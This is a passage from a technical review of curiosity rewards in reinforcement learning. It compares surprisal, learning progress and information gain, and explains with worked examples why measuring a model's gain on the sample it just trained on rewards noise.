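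A control experiment supports this reading. Achiam and Sastry also ran agents whose bonus was the surprisal of a randomly initialized model that never trained. This bonus contains no information about what the agent has learned, and the agents failed on most tasks, but they solved MountainCar. Solving it apparently required only a bonus that kept varying from place to place. Learning progress probably failed there because it gave no signal, rather than a misleading one.

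### Why surprisal did better

Learning progress should be the better reward in the long run, because it fades once the model is complete and leaves the agent to pursue the extrinsic reward, while surprisal keeps drawing the agent to noise. Achiam and Sastry acknowledge this but argue that it may not matter, because a bonus is mostly useful long before the model is complete. If the agent finds the extrinsic reward early enough, it never reaches the stage where surprisal draws it to noise.

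The argument depends on the noise being weak as well as on timing. A television that jumps at random among 128 equally likely channels gives 7 bits of surprisal per jump once the model has learned the odds. A corridor whose views give 5 bits of surprisal at first gives less as the model learns it. An agent with a surprisal bonus will therefore prefer the television long before its model of the rest of the environment is complete. The argument also requires an extrinsic reward for the agent to find. It doesn't help a designer who wants the agent to build a good world model for its own sake, because that agent must keep exploring late in training, when surprisal is least reliable.

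None of the nine tasks seriously tests the argument. The five robot tasks are deterministic, so surprisal ranks transitions exactly as the ideal bonus would, even though it drops the entropy. Learning progress still omits the error that remains. Kim and colleagues similarly treat the current loss as a fair substitute for the expected gain when the model can learn the dynamics and training improves it steadily without needing easier material first. In a deterministic task with a capable model, protection against noise has little value, and the delay in the progress reward is a disadvantage.

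The Atari games are random only because each action repeats for a random number of frames. This spreads some uncertainty over the whole game instead of concentrating it in one place that the agent could seek out. Learning progress was more competitive in these games, with faster results than surprisal on BankHeist, though surprisal still did better on Venture.

The surprisal bonus also had an advantage over plain prediction error. The model forecasts a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension of the next state, and its surprisal in each dimension is

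squared error ÷ (2 × variance) + log(standard deviation) + a constant

An error therefore counts for more where the model was confident. Agents given a surprisal bonus learned the harder robot tasks much faster than agents given a bonus for prediction error alone, and they did not forget them afterwards. Achiam and Sastry infer that the variance carries additional information about how new a transition is. This cannot explain why learning progress did worse than surprisal, since both use the same forecasts, but it does mean that learning progress was compared with a stronger method than the simple error bonus of Schmidhuber's 1990 system.

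Aubret and colleagues attribute the weak performance of learning progress and VIME to the difficulty of estimating a reduction in uncertainty. Their explanation fits the small, delayed and sometimes missing rewards described above. Xu and colleagues ran surprisal again with TRPO on five robot tasks with rare rewards, using 20 runs per method. They compared it with their own bonus, which averages the surprisal over many possible models and subtracts a term for the agent's uncertainty about which model is right. This bonus beat plain surprisal on all five tasks, though VIME did best on MountainCar. They did not test learning progress.

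Achiam and Sastry did not compare learning progress with prediction error in a task with a strong source of noise that the agent could visit at will. Hou and colleagues did, using the car in the valley described in the first section. Learning progress did worse than prediction error without the noise, as in 2017, but far better with it. Even without the noise, their learning-progress agent explored most of the valley. They estimated progress differently and changed the task, so the two experiments are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that the zero bonus in 2017 came from how the agent measured progress rather than from the idea of rewarding it.

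## On which sample the gain is measured, and how noise gets in

Achiam and Sastry scored both of their models on transitions that neither had trained on. Scoring them on the sample that produced the update is simpler, since the agent already has it. But a model nearly always fits a sample better just after training on it, even if the sample was pure noise. Measuring the gain this way can therefore reward the agent for noise, which learning progress was supposed to prevent.

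*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compared the options in a setting without a moving agent. A neural network has to learn several tasks, and instead of taking actions, a separate program chooses which task supplies the next batch of training examples. The effect of the reward itself is easier to see in this setting because the reward arrives at once and every task is always available.

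### Five ways to measure a gain

The program that chooses the task is a multi-armed bandit algorithm, named after a row of slot machines. It repeatedly picks one option, sees the payoff of that option only, and shifts its choices towards options that have paid well. Graves and colleagues used a version called Exp3.S, which allows for the best option changing over time, and had it make 5% of its choices at random. Each round has four steps:

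1. Choose a task and draw a batch of examples from it.
2. Train the network on the batch.
3. Measure the gain and divide it by the time needed to process the batch.
4. Rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1, and pass it to the bandit algorithm as the reward.

The rescaling maps the 20th percentile of past gains to −1 and the 80th to 1, and clips values outside that range. The five loss-based signals differ only in how they measure the gain in step 3.

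| Signal | Name in the 2017 paper | How it measures the fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sample gain | prediction gain | on the batch the network has just trained on |
| Gradient approximation | gradient prediction gain | on the same batch, estimated without scoring it again |
| Fresh-sample gain | self prediction gain | on a new batch from the same task |
| Target gain | target prediction gain | on a new batch from the task the designer cares about |
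| Mean gain | mean prediction gain | on a new batch from a task drawn at random |

The gradient approximation uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each of the network's weights. A small step straight down the gradient lowers the loss on the batch in proportion to the gradient's squared length, so the squared length can approximate the gain. Graves and colleagues point out that target gain is very noisy and that early in training the network may be unable to improve on a hard target at all, though target gain seems the most direct measure of what the designer wants. Mean gain is for designers who care about all the tasks equally, and drawing the test task at random adds more noise.

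Graves and colleagues also proposed signals that measure growth in the network's complexity instead of using the loss. They based these on minimum description length, the principle behind Schmidhuber's bit count. A network trained to keep its description short should become more complex only when this helps it compress the data, so growing complexity should indicate that it has found structure. The main version keeps a probability distribution over the weights and measures how far each update moves it away from a simple reference distribution. Another version, which takes less computation, measures the growth in the squared size of the weights.

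### Where the bias comes from

The error in same-sample gain follows from a short calculation. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on a sample x, and let a be the step size. Training on x changes the weights by −a × g(x). If the step is small, the loss on any sample x′ then falls by about a times the dot product of g(x′) and g(x), which is large when the two gradients point the same way. The two gains are therefore

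same-sample gain ≈ a × |g(x)|²

fresh-sample gain ≈ a × g(x′) · g(x)

Now average over many samples from one source. Because x and x′ are independent, the average fresh-sample gain is a times the squared length of the average gradient. This is also the true expected progress, the amount by which one update lowers the average loss on the source. The average of a squared length is larger than the squared length of the average, and the difference is the variance. So

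expected same-sample gain = true expected progress + a × gradient variance

Graves and colleagues omit the factor a from the last term of their equation. They are still right that if two sources offer equal progress, same-sample gain is higher on the one with the noisier gradients. But the factor matters for possible remedies, because progress and bias both shrink in proportion to a. Training the whole network more slowly therefore makes the reward smaller without reducing the bias relative to progress.

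### A constant source and a noisy one

Suppose the model is a single number m that forecasts the next observation x, and the loss is ½(x − m)². A step of size 0.1 moves m a tenth of the way towards x. This leaves 90% of the gap, so the loss on x falls to 81% of its previous value, and the same-sample gain is always 19% of the loss before the update.

The first source always returns the same value, one unit away from m. The loss is 0.5 and the gain is 0.095. Since every future observation will be identical, the true progress is also 0.095.

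The second source is pure noise with a standard deviation of 3, and m is already at its mean, so the model has nothing left to learn. The average loss is 4.5, and the measured gain is 19% of that, or 0.855. The true progress is −0.045, because each update moves m away from the mean towards a random value, which raises the expected loss. The gap between the two is 0.9, which equals the step size times the variance, 0.1 × 9.

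An agent rewarded with same-sample gain would thus get nine times as much reward from the noise as from the source it can learn. The difference also grows with time, because the constant source can give at most 0.5 in total, which is all its removable loss, while the noise keeps giving about 0.9 per visit indefinitely as m moves around the mean. An agent that measures learning progress on the sample it has just trained on therefore faces the noisy TV problem again.

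Fresh-sample gain avoids this trap, since it averages −0.045 on the noise, but single readings are unreliable. On a third source with the same noise and a mean one unit away from m, the true progress is 0.05 per update. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single fresh-sample reading has a standard deviation of about 1. The agent would need roughly 400 readings before the standard error of their average was as small as the progress itself, and at this step size m would have stopped improving long before then. For small steps and bell-curve gradients, fresh-sample gain has half the variance of same-sample gain, although Graves and colleagues say its variance is higher because it uses two samples. It is harder to measure because its average is so much smaller, 0.05 against 0.95 for same-sample gain on this source.

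Kuznetsova, Kumar and Tyers (2021), in *A bandit approach to curriculum generation for automatic speech recognition*, saw what may be the same bias in a working system. They trained a speech recognizer on 27 hours of Tatar and sorted the recordings into five levels by how well the audio files compress, since noisy audio compresses badly. The bandit algorithm UCB1 went through the noisier recordings first when it used same-sample gain, but went from easy to hard when it used fresh-sample gain. The noisier levels also contained longer recordings, so noise may not be the only cause. A second bandit algorithm showed no clear order with either gain.

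The order made little difference to the result. With UCB1, the recognizer got 86.5% of words wrong after training with same-sample gain and 85.2% with fresh-sample gain, and with the other algorithm the results were nearly equal. Kuznetsova and colleagues also changed the definition of fresh-sample gain by subtracting the new loss on the fresh batch from the old loss on the training batch, so the reward includes the chance difference in difficulty between the two batches. That difference averages out to zero but makes each measurement even noisier. A later paper on the same problem, *Curriculum optimization for low-resource speech recognition* (2022), used fresh-sample gain and described it as unbiased.

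Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*. A program chose among four groups of images for a classifier to train on. In one group the labels were always correct. In the others, a new label was drawn at random from two, three or four options every time an image appeared, so the classifier could learn the odds of each label but not predict which would be drawn. One reward they tested was the squared length of the gradient, the same formula as the gradient approximation. They measured the area under the classifier's loss curve during training, weighted the groups equally, and scaled the result so that uniform sampling scored 1.

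| Reward for choosing a group | Color photographs | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform sampling) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prediction error | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Squared gradient length | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Gradient weighted by momentum | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The squared gradient length drew the program towards noise, though much less than prediction error did. Blad and colleagues propose the reward in the last row. It multiplies each sample's gradient, weight by weight, by the momentum, a running average of recent gradients in which random directions cancel. This is close to the formula for fresh-sample gain, with an average over earlier samples in place of g(x′). But they ignore the sign of each product, so the result measures how strongly a sample bears on what the network is currently learning, not whether the loss will fall. The reward protected the classifier from noise, but the classifier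 didn't learn noticeably faster than it did with uniform sampling. Hou and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the first network's error.

### Letting each learner shrink its own steps

The bias is proportional to the step size, so a smaller step reduces the reward from noise. At a step of 0.01, the pure-noise source in the example yields about 0.09 per visit instead of 0.855. But the constant source then yields only 0.01, so the reward from noise is still nine times as large. To remove this advantage, the step size has to shrink for the noise source alone.

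If a learner keeps a separate estimate for each source and uses a step of 1/n on the nth visit, each estimate is the plain average of everything it has seen from that source. The same-sample gain from the noise then falls to about 9/n, which is 0.09 after 100 visits. The reward fades at the same rate as Schmidhuber's whole-history reward did for this kind of model, and the agent does not have to store any history. However, once its steps have shrunk to almost nothing, the learner cannot follow a source that later changes.

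Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, studied learners that can make their steps larger or smaller. Their testbed is a bandit problem in which each action produces a number from one target, and a separate learner estimates that target's current mean with the update rule from the example. The first problem has four targets. One is constant, two are distractors with a fixed mean and a lot of noise, and one is a drifter whose mean changes by a small random amount at every moment, whether or not the agent samples it. The goal is low error on all four, so the agent should sample everything at first and then spend most of its time on the drifter, the only target about which there is always something new to learn.

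They tested 14 intrinsic rewards in more than 50,000 combinations of reward and settings, running each combination 200 times. One of the simplest rewards was weight change, the distance an update moves the learner's estimate. It rewards the amount of learning, regardless of whether the loss fell. Like same-sample gain, it grows with both the step size and the error.

When every learner used the same fixed step size, the distractors kept producing large errors and therefore large updates, so an agent rewarded for weight change kept choosing them. Linke and colleagues then gave each learner Autostep, which raises the step size when successive errors have the same sign and lowers it when the sign keeps flipping. On a distractor, the errors flip around the mean, so the steps shrink and the reward falls. On the drifter, the estimate lags behind the moving target, so successive errors tend to have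 the same sign and the steps stay large. The same reward now led the agent to the drifter, but only after it had spent some time on the distractors, because a learner needs a fair amount of data before its step size shrinks.

Linke and colleagues call such learners introspective, and conclude that designers should improve the learners and keep the reward simple. The size of the effects supports improving the learners more strongly than keeping the reward simple. Autostep cut the average error by about half across the rewards. With Autostep, the error was 0.108 when the reward was weight change, 0.124 when the reward left the agent choosing almost uniformly, and 0.292 when the reward was squared error, which did worst.

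The choice of reward mattered more in a harder problem with eight targets: three moving, three noisy and two constant. One of the moving targets occasionally made large jumps. Weight change produced the lowest error of the eight rewards and clearly beat uniform choice. Two rewards did worse than uniform choice because they sent the agent to the jumping target nearly all the time. One of these was an approximation to Bayesian surprise that wrongly assumed the targets were normally distributed.

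Linke and colleagues found that a reward for falling error did poorly in their first problem, and they left it out of the hardest one. They treat it as the counterpart of Graves's same-sample gain, but it subtracts the error on the latest observation from the error on the one before, so it scores the old and new estimates on different data. When a target drifts and the error stays roughly level, that difference averages zero, even though each update is useful because the error would otherwise grow. Scoring both estimates on the same observation would have given a positive reward. The poor result is therefore evidence against comparing errors across time, but it provides little evidence about same-sample gain.

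Self-adjusting step sizes are harder to obtain in a deep network, where all the tasks share the same weights. Linke and colleagues suggest that common training methods such as RMSProp and Adam could provide them, and report that RMSProp gave similar results in their testbed. Both methods divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) found in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* that this division can move the step size in the wrong direction. They had a learner track a noisy target whose speed of drift changed every 50,000 steps. Faster drift requires larger steps, but it also produces larger errors, which made RMSProp's steps smaller. IDBD, the older method on which Autostep is based, followed the best step size closely.

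The division also leaves some of the reward for noise. On pure noise, an update divided by its own typical size has about the same average size however long the learner trains, so weight change never fades. This is hard to reconcile with Linke and colleagues' remark about RMSProp, for which they give no figures. When Degris and colleagues made the targets ten times larger or smaller, IDBD's best setting shifted by five orders of magnitude, so IDBD is difficult to use in a network whose gradients vary widely in size.

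Even a learner with well-adjusted step sizes can mislead the agent if it learns badly for some other reason. *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (McLeod, Lo and colleagues, 2022) put an agent in a T-shaped maze with four goals and rewarded it for the total weight change of its predictors, which estimated what it would collect by heading for each goal. Two goals gave constant signals, one gave a noisy signal (the distractor) and one gave a signal that drifted over time (the drifter). All the predictors adjusted their own step sizes, but some also learned the routes through the maze separately from the signals at the goals, so only a small part of the prediction had to change when a signal drifted. With these predictors the agent ended up visiting mainly the drifter, as it should. With a standard method that learned everything together, it went to the distractor instead.

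### Text, copying and question answering

The bias in same-sample gain should have been a serious handicap in the experiments of Graves and colleagues. They compared all their signals on three sets of tasks, with ten runs each, using an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). The baseline was uniform sampling, which gives every task the same share of training.

The first set was meant to show which data each signal favors. It used eleven statistical models of the text of the King James Bible, each predicting the next character from a different maximum number of preceding characters, from 0 to 10. Each model generated a million characters. Text from the longer-context models has more structure and less randomness. A good signal should therefore move the network towards the source with the longest context, and training on that source alone is the quickest way to learn it.

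The loss-based signals moved toward the sources with longer contexts, but slowly and without settling firmly. Early in training they favored the sources with short contexts. Graves and colleagues suggest this may be desirable, since simple data may be more efficient to learn from at first. But these sources are also the most random, so a bias towards noise would produce the same preference. Most of the complexity-based signals moved quickly to the longest context and stayed there.

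In the second set, the network read a sequence of random bit patterns and had to reproduce it a given number of times. Sequence length and the number of repeats each ran from 1 to 13, giving 169 tasks, and the target was the hardest. A network trained only on the target learned nothing. Same-sample, fresh-sample and target gain all reached the target somewhat faster than uniform sampling, mainly because of a better start. The gradient approximation was much slower than uniform sampling.

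The third set was bAbI, a collection of 20 kinds of simple reasoning questions about short made-up stories. A task counted as complete when the network got fewer than 5% of its questions wrong. Same-sample gain clearly beat uniform sampling in both speed and the number of tasks completed. It kept the network on one of the harder tasks, finding a path between two places, until the network had solved it. It also led the network through questions that depend on one, two and three facts in that order, although the program had no information about how the tasks were related. Fresh-sample gain helped in the same ways but less, and the other loss-based signals matched uniform sampling or did worse.

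Graves and colleagues conclude that same-sample gain was the most consistent signal for ordinary training. For networks trained with a probability distribution over their weights, a gradient version of the complexity signal worked best, and the network solved the copying target about twice as fast as with uniform sampling. They also call uniform sampling a surprisingly strong benchmark. Their explanation is that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest also produce the largest consistent gradients, so these tasks dominate the updates even when every task gets equal time. On this account, uniform sampling wastes only the time spent on the other tasks.

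Glover and Hokamp (2019), in *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning*, found no advantage for same-sample gain over uniform sampling. They trained the language model BERT on eight language-understanding tasks, using the method and settings of Graves and colleagues with same-sample gain as the reward. The average score was 78.9, against 79.1 for uniform sampling, with three runs each. In early tests, raising the total same-sample gain also "did not correlate well" with a lower average loss at the end. They reached 80.5 by sampling tasks in fixed proportions, computed from the records of earlier runs that had used a different reward. That reward was higher for tasks on which the model was still doing badly, as long as its loss there had fallen since the last visit.

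### Why a biased signal could win

Same-sample gain most likely succeeded because two of the three sets of tasks contain hardly any irreducible noise. In the copying tasks the input is random, but it fully determines the correct output, and the bAbI questions have definite answers. The gradients still vary while the network is learning, because different examples call for different corrections. Once the network predicts every example correctly, all the gradients are close to zero and so is their variance. On such tasks, the bias rewards material the network has not yet mastered. It keeps drawing the learner to material it has finished learning only where the variance remains.

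The loss function also limits the effect of noise. All three experiments used cross-entropy, the log loss for choosing among categories. Its gradient at the network's output is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, and for a choice among characters the squared length of that difference can't exceed 2, however random the source. Squared error has no such limit, and in the example of the single number m, tripling the standard deviation of the noise makes the reward from it nine times as large.

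Batching also helps. Graves and colleagues drew each batch of 16 or 32 sequences from a single task, and averaging over a batch divides the gradient variance by the batch size. If the learner in the example trained on the average loss over 32 observations from the noisy source, the same-sample gain there would drop from 0.855 to 0.027. The constant source would still give 0.095, so the two would be ranked correctly. Cutting off extreme gains also reduces the reward from noise, which comes partly from rare large values. Cutting them off would not have been enough by itself, because without batching the noisy source gives a larger gain than the constant one on about three visits out of four.

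Fresh-sample gain helps little when the bias is this small. It still gives the bandit algorithm a reward that is lower on average and quite noisy, and the algorithm has to use that reward to identify the best task before a different task becomes best. With ten runs per signal, some of the difference between the two signals on bAbI may also be chance.

None of this helps the gradient approximation. For very small steps it should agree with same-sample gain, but real steps can overshoot. Suppose the loss in the example were twenty times as steep. A step of 0.1 would then carry m to a point equally far on the other side of the observation. The loss would not change, so the same-sample gain would be zero, while the squared gradient would be at its largest for that distance. The approximation also assumes that each step goes straight down the slope, but Graves and colleagues trained with RMSProp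 and momentum, so their networks' steps did not.

*Manifold Bandits* (2026) uses a similar signal for language models. It chooses training prompts by the variance of the rewards that a model's sampled answers receive, because the model has nothing to compare when every answer to a prompt gets the same reward. It mentions the length of the gradient as a more direct measure in principle. Both measures carry the risk described here. If a faulty grader marks the answers to a prompt right or wrong by coin toss, the variance is as high as two possible marks allow, but the model can't learn anything from the prompt.

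An agent exploring an environment has few of the advantages that Graves and colleagues' networks had. It usually gets one observation at a time from a given situation and can't request 32 more. Its world model often predicts continuous quantities with squared error, and its surroundings may well contain a source of noise that never fades. Fresh-sample gain is also harder to measure, because the agent has to return to the same situation for the second sample.

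## How closely learning progress matches information gain

Every measure of gain so far depends on a particular network and how it trains. We can judge whether such a measure captures learning at all by comparing it with what a perfect learner would learn from the same observation.

A perfect learner does not settle on one world model. It assigns a probability to every set of rules that the environment might follow, and after each observation it applies Bayes' rule: rules that made the observation likely gain weight, and the others lose it. The information gain is how far the observation moves these beliefs:

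information gain = KL(beliefs after the observation ‖ beliefs before it)

Before acting, the agent can average this over the outcomes it expects. The average is the mutual information between the next observation and the unknown rules, which Aubret and colleagues describe as the decrease in disorder that one variable brings to another. It also equals

expected information gain = expected surprisal − expected entropy of the outcome once the rules are known

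The second term is the irreducible noise, averaged over the rules the agent still considers possible. Subtracting it leaves the agent's estimate of its reducible loss. Achiam and Sastry could not compute the true reducible loss, but a Bayesian learner can estimate it by averaging over the possible rules.

Information gain is a natural standard for judging learning progress because it is zero once the agent knows the odds, even if the outcomes are still random. The expected gains from a series of observations also add up to the information in the whole series, so an agent cannot collect the same information twice, unlike the small network that could do so because it kept forgetting one of two rooms. Information gain does depend on the agent's initial beliefs, and it counts all information about the rules equally, whether or not it is useful to the designer.

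### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose an agent tosses a coin and at first considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its forecast of heads on the next toss is then (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the same-sample gain is ln(2/3) − ln(1/2), or 0.288 nats. That toss also makes a heads probability of 0.9 more plausible by a factor of 1.8, and a heads probability of 0.1 only a fifth as plausible as before. Over all possible probabilities of heads, the information gain from this shift in beliefs is 0.193 nats.

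| Reward in nats | First head | One more head after 50 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Same-sample gain | 0.288 | 0.0097 |
| Information gain | 0.193 | 0.0049 |

After 100 tosses, the agent has a good estimate of the coin's bias but still can't predict the next toss, so surprisal is as high as on the first toss. Same-sample gain has fallen to about a thirtieth of its first value and information gain to about a fortieth. An agent with either of these rewards would eventually leave the coin for something else. But same-sample gain is always larger than information gain, by a factor of 1.5 at first and almost 2 later.

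### Why the gain exceeds the information

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that information gain never exceeds same-sample gain, which they call prediction gain, for a broad class of Bayesian models. These models estimate how likely the agent is to encounter a given state, such as a particular screen in a game, by averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses, weighted by belief in each. The proof assumes that training on a state never lowers the probability that any hypothesis assigns to it.

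They also derived the exact difference. When the individual hypotheses are fixed and only their weights change, as with the coin,

same-sample gain = information gain + KL(beliefs after one such observation ‖ beliefs after two)

The extra term is how far the agent's beliefs would move if it saw the same outcome again. For the first head it is 0.095 nats, the gain of 0.288 minus the information of 0.193. After many tosses, a second head would move the agent's beliefs about as far as the first did, so the gain approaches twice the information.

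For these models, the inequality guarantees that the agent learned little when the gain is small, but not that it learned much when the gain is large. The theorem also does not cover an ordinary neural network, which holds one set of weights and has no beliefs to update. With a fixed step size, such a network can show a large same-sample gain on pure noise forever, because of the gradient variance described in the previous section. Hou and colleagues offer a separate theorem for their own learning-progress reward.

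Bellemare and colleagues converted the gain into a pseudo-count and based their bonus on that. The pseudo-count is the number of times a simple counter would need to have seen a state for one more sighting to change its estimate by the same amount. For the coin, the pseudo-count of heads is 1 before the first toss and 51 after 50 heads and 50 tails. The same-sample gain is never larger than one divided by this count, which is 0.0196 after those 100 tosses. Their bonus was proportional to one divided by the square root of the count, which is 0.14 after the same tosses, so it fades far more slowly than the information gain. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) accordingly describes the pseudo-count bonus as close to prediction gain but more conservative in the long run.

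With this bonus, an agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most earlier agents scored close to zero. The result supports rewarding unfamiliar states, but it is weak evidence for rewarding information gain, because the two rewards differ greatly once a state is familiar.

### VIME's approximation

The coin has one unknown number, so its information gain is easy to compute. In a neural world model, every weight is unknown, and Bayes' rule requires an integral over all possible settings of the weights. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates the exact beliefs with a separate bell curve for each weight. The curve's mean is the network's best estimate of the weight, and its width is the remaining uncertainty.

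For each transition, VIME computes how far one training step on that transition alone would move the bell curves. The KL divergence between the moved curves and the current ones is the reward. The algorithm then discards the trial step, and trains the network later on random samples from a memory of recent transitions. For the means of the bell curves, the reward is approximately

½ × (step size)² × sum over all weights of (gradient² × variance of the weight)

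Without the last factor, this would be the squared length of the gradient, which noise inflates. The variance is meant to correct for that, because a weight already estimated precisely contributes little even when its gradient is large. VIME's resistance to noise therefore depends on the bell curves narrowing as data accumulate. Bellemare and colleagues consider the method equivalent to a second-order approximation of prediction gain.

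VIME also divides each reward by a typical value from recent trajectories. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the incentive to explore still fades, because the rewards for different transitions become equal once the network has learned everything. But if all the rewards shrink in proportion, as they would for a set of equally familiar coins with different biases, the division cancels the shrinkage and the incentive doesn't fade.

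Houthooft and colleagues also connected information gain to Schmidhuber's compression progress. If the agent measures description length with the same Bayesian approximation, and the approximation is perfect, then compression progress is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the old beliefs to the new ones. For the first head this is 0.307 nats instead of 0.193. For the head after 100 tosses both directions give 0.0049, because they are nearly equal when beliefs change only slightly. The choice of direction made no significant difference in their experiments.

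On three simulated control tasks with rare rewards, VIME's agents reached the goal in most cases, while agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never did. These results do not show how accurately VIME approximates information gain. The tasks are deterministic, so they contain no noise for the agent to avoid, and Houthooft and colleagues had no exact information gain to compare with.

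A later comparison also suggests that how well an agent explores is a poor test of how accurately its reward measures information gain. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2022) describes VIME as extremely demanding computationally because it needs a model update for every transition. The paper's own world model instead describes each transition with a hidden variable, and the reward is how much the network's estimate of that variable changes once the next state is known. This takes no weight update, but it measures information about a single transition rather than about the rules of the environment. The agent still visited about 73% of the regions of HalfCheetah, compared with 49% for VIME, and the two did about equally well on MountainCar.

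An even simpler estimate uses only the size of the weight change. Kim and colleagues point out that this is enough to estimate information gain when beliefs have a simple form such as a bell curve. For a bell curve of fixed width, the information gain is the squared shift of the mean divided by twice the variance. This partly justifies the weight-change reward that Linke and colleagues tested, as long as the uncertainty is similar for all the weights and changes little.

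### Scoring an observation by what it predicts later

Same-sample gain exceeds information gain because it tests the learner on something it has just seen. Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, tested the learner on later observations instead. Their agent, NDIGO, has a recurrent network as its world model, which carries a memory of past observations. The reward for an observation is

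loss on what the agent sees H steps later, predicted without this observation − the same loss, predicted with it

Both predictions come from the same weights and differ only in the contents of the memory, so the agent needs no second copy of the network. The agent is therefore rewarded for finding out facts about its current surroundings, such as where an object is. Watching a screen of static gives almost no reward, because one frame does not help to predict another.

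Azar and colleagues tested this in a grid of five rooms, where the agent saw only the 5 by 5 cells around it. One room held an object that stayed in the same random position for the whole 400-step episode. In the first test, another room held an object that jumped to a random cell at every step. In the second, that other object moved one cell in a random direction at each step. The table shows how many steps, on average, each trained agent had the objects in view.

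| Reward | Test 1: fixed object | Test 1: jumping object | Test 2: fixed object | Test 2: drifting object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 14 | 25 | 41 | 17 |
| Prediction error | 0 | 158 | 0 | 357 |
| Fall in error after weight updates | 27 | 23 | 38 | 23 |
| NDIGO, 1 step ahead | 121 | 19 | 0 | 356 |
| NDIGO, 2 steps ahead | 154 | 7 | 0 | 351 |
| NDIGO, 4 steps ahead | 300 | 1 | 291 | 0 |

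All three versions of NDIGO preferred the fixed object to the jumping one, but the versions that predicted one or two steps ahead still got stuck watching the drifting object. Its current position is a good guide to its next one, so every look improves a prediction, even though the agent has nothing left to learn about how the object moves. Four steps later the object could be in many more places, so the reward for watching it is much lower.

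A longer horizon can make performance worse. In a maze of six rooms, agents that looked one step ahead reached the last room in 68% of episodes and those that looked two steps ahead in 82%, but those that looked five or ten steps ahead never reached it. Agents using the ordinary learning-progress reward, which compared two versions of the weights, behaved much like agents moving at random in both five-room tests and never got past the first object in the maze.

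### A sequence model in place of the updated model

NDIGO compares what a network predicts with and without an observation. This approach suits today's large sequence models because they can learn in context, meaning that their predictions improve as they read more examples even though their weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues left open whether in-context learning could supply the learning that curiosity requires. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely rewards computed this way can match information gain.

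A transformer is first trained to predict what happens under random actions in many environments drawn from a family whose rules vary, and its weights are then frozen. A second network, the policy, trains in newly drawn environments using only intrinsic rewards from the frozen transformer. Because the transformer adapts to each environment by reading observations instead of through gradient updates, this method avoids retraining a world model within every trajectory. That retraining had made learning-progress rewards impractical at a large scale.

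Their proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The rules do not change within an episode, and the next state depends only on the rules, the current state and the action.
- The sequence model makes exactly the predictions that Bayes' rule would give.
- The agent can hide one observation from the model, and the predictions remain exactly Bayesian.
- Enough data will reveal the rules.
- The policy chooses actions from past observations alone, so a future action carries no extra information about the rules.
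- For one of the results, the influence of the current state on the distant future dies out.

They compare surprisal, same-sample gain and a new reward of their own, which extends NDIGO from one later observation to all of them:

summed future gain = total loss on all later observations with this one hidden − total loss with this one visible

### Where the match fails

In general Markov environments, where the next state depends on the current one, the agent cannot compute same-sample gain from the sequence model's predictions. It would need the probability of the last outcome given the previous state and beliefs already updated on that outcome. But a sequence model only predicts what follows the end of its context. If the context stops before the outcome, the beliefs don't yet include it, and if the context includes the outcome, the model predicts the next step instead. A system with access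 to the model's beliefs could make the calculation.

The agent can compute the other two rewards, but neither equals information gain. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any reward that uses a finite number of the model's predictions over a finite horizon, there is a partly random Markov environment in which the reward's average differs from the information gain.

The proof uses an environment with two states, which switches state with an unknown probability θ at each step. The probability of any sequence of Q states is a polynomial in θ, so when the agent averages over its starting beliefs, only the first Q − 1 moments (the averages of θ, θ² and so on) of those beliefs matter. Two different starting beliefs can share all these moments. They then lead to identical predictions over Q steps, so any reward built from those predictions has the same average under both. Information gain also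 depends on the average entropy of a switch. Entropy is not a polynomial in θ, so its average, and therefore the information gain, can differ between the two.

The theorem rules out an exact match but not a close one. In this example, the difference must shrink as the horizon grows, because a polynomial of high enough degree can follow the entropy curve as closely as desired. The breakdown of each reward gives a better idea of how large the errors can be. Expected surprisal is information gain plus the entropy of the outcome, which is the noisy-TV problem. For the summed future gain,

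expected reward = information gain + link between this state and the next − information about the rules that this observation would still add if the later ones were already known

In a long enough episode, the later observations are enough to reveal the rules, so the last term disappears, but the middle one remains. Suppose the agent already knows that the two-state environment switches 10% of the time. It has nothing left to learn, but each observation still helps to predict the next state, so the agent receives an average reward of 0.146 nats per step for as long as it watches. The same error kept NDIGO's agents at the drifting object. In the two-state environment, NDIGO's reward would also be 0.146 nats when it looks one step ahead, but only 0.032 when it looks four steps ahead.

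Looking further ahead introduces a different error in NDIGO. A single distant observation reveals little about the rules, so the reward misses most of the information. In principle, an agent could avoid both errors by skipping a long stretch of time and then scoring a very long block of observations. The reward approaches information gain as both the gap and the block grow without limit. Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that any weighted sum of such with-and-without comparisons must put its weight on ever longer gaps if it is to approach information gain in every environment. They consider this impractical because a sequence model would have to average over everything that might have happened during the gap.

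### Separate experiments

The results are better when the outcome of an action depends on the rules but not on the previous state, as in coin tosses, many laboratory experiments, and choosing examples to label. Same-sample gain is then easy to compute. The agent adds the outcome to the context, proposes the same action again, and reads off the probability of the same outcome. For the coin, the probability of a second head after the first is 2/3.

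In this setting, the link between one state and the next disappears, and the two rewards bracket the yardstick:

expected summed future gain ≤ expected information gain ≤ expected same-sample gain

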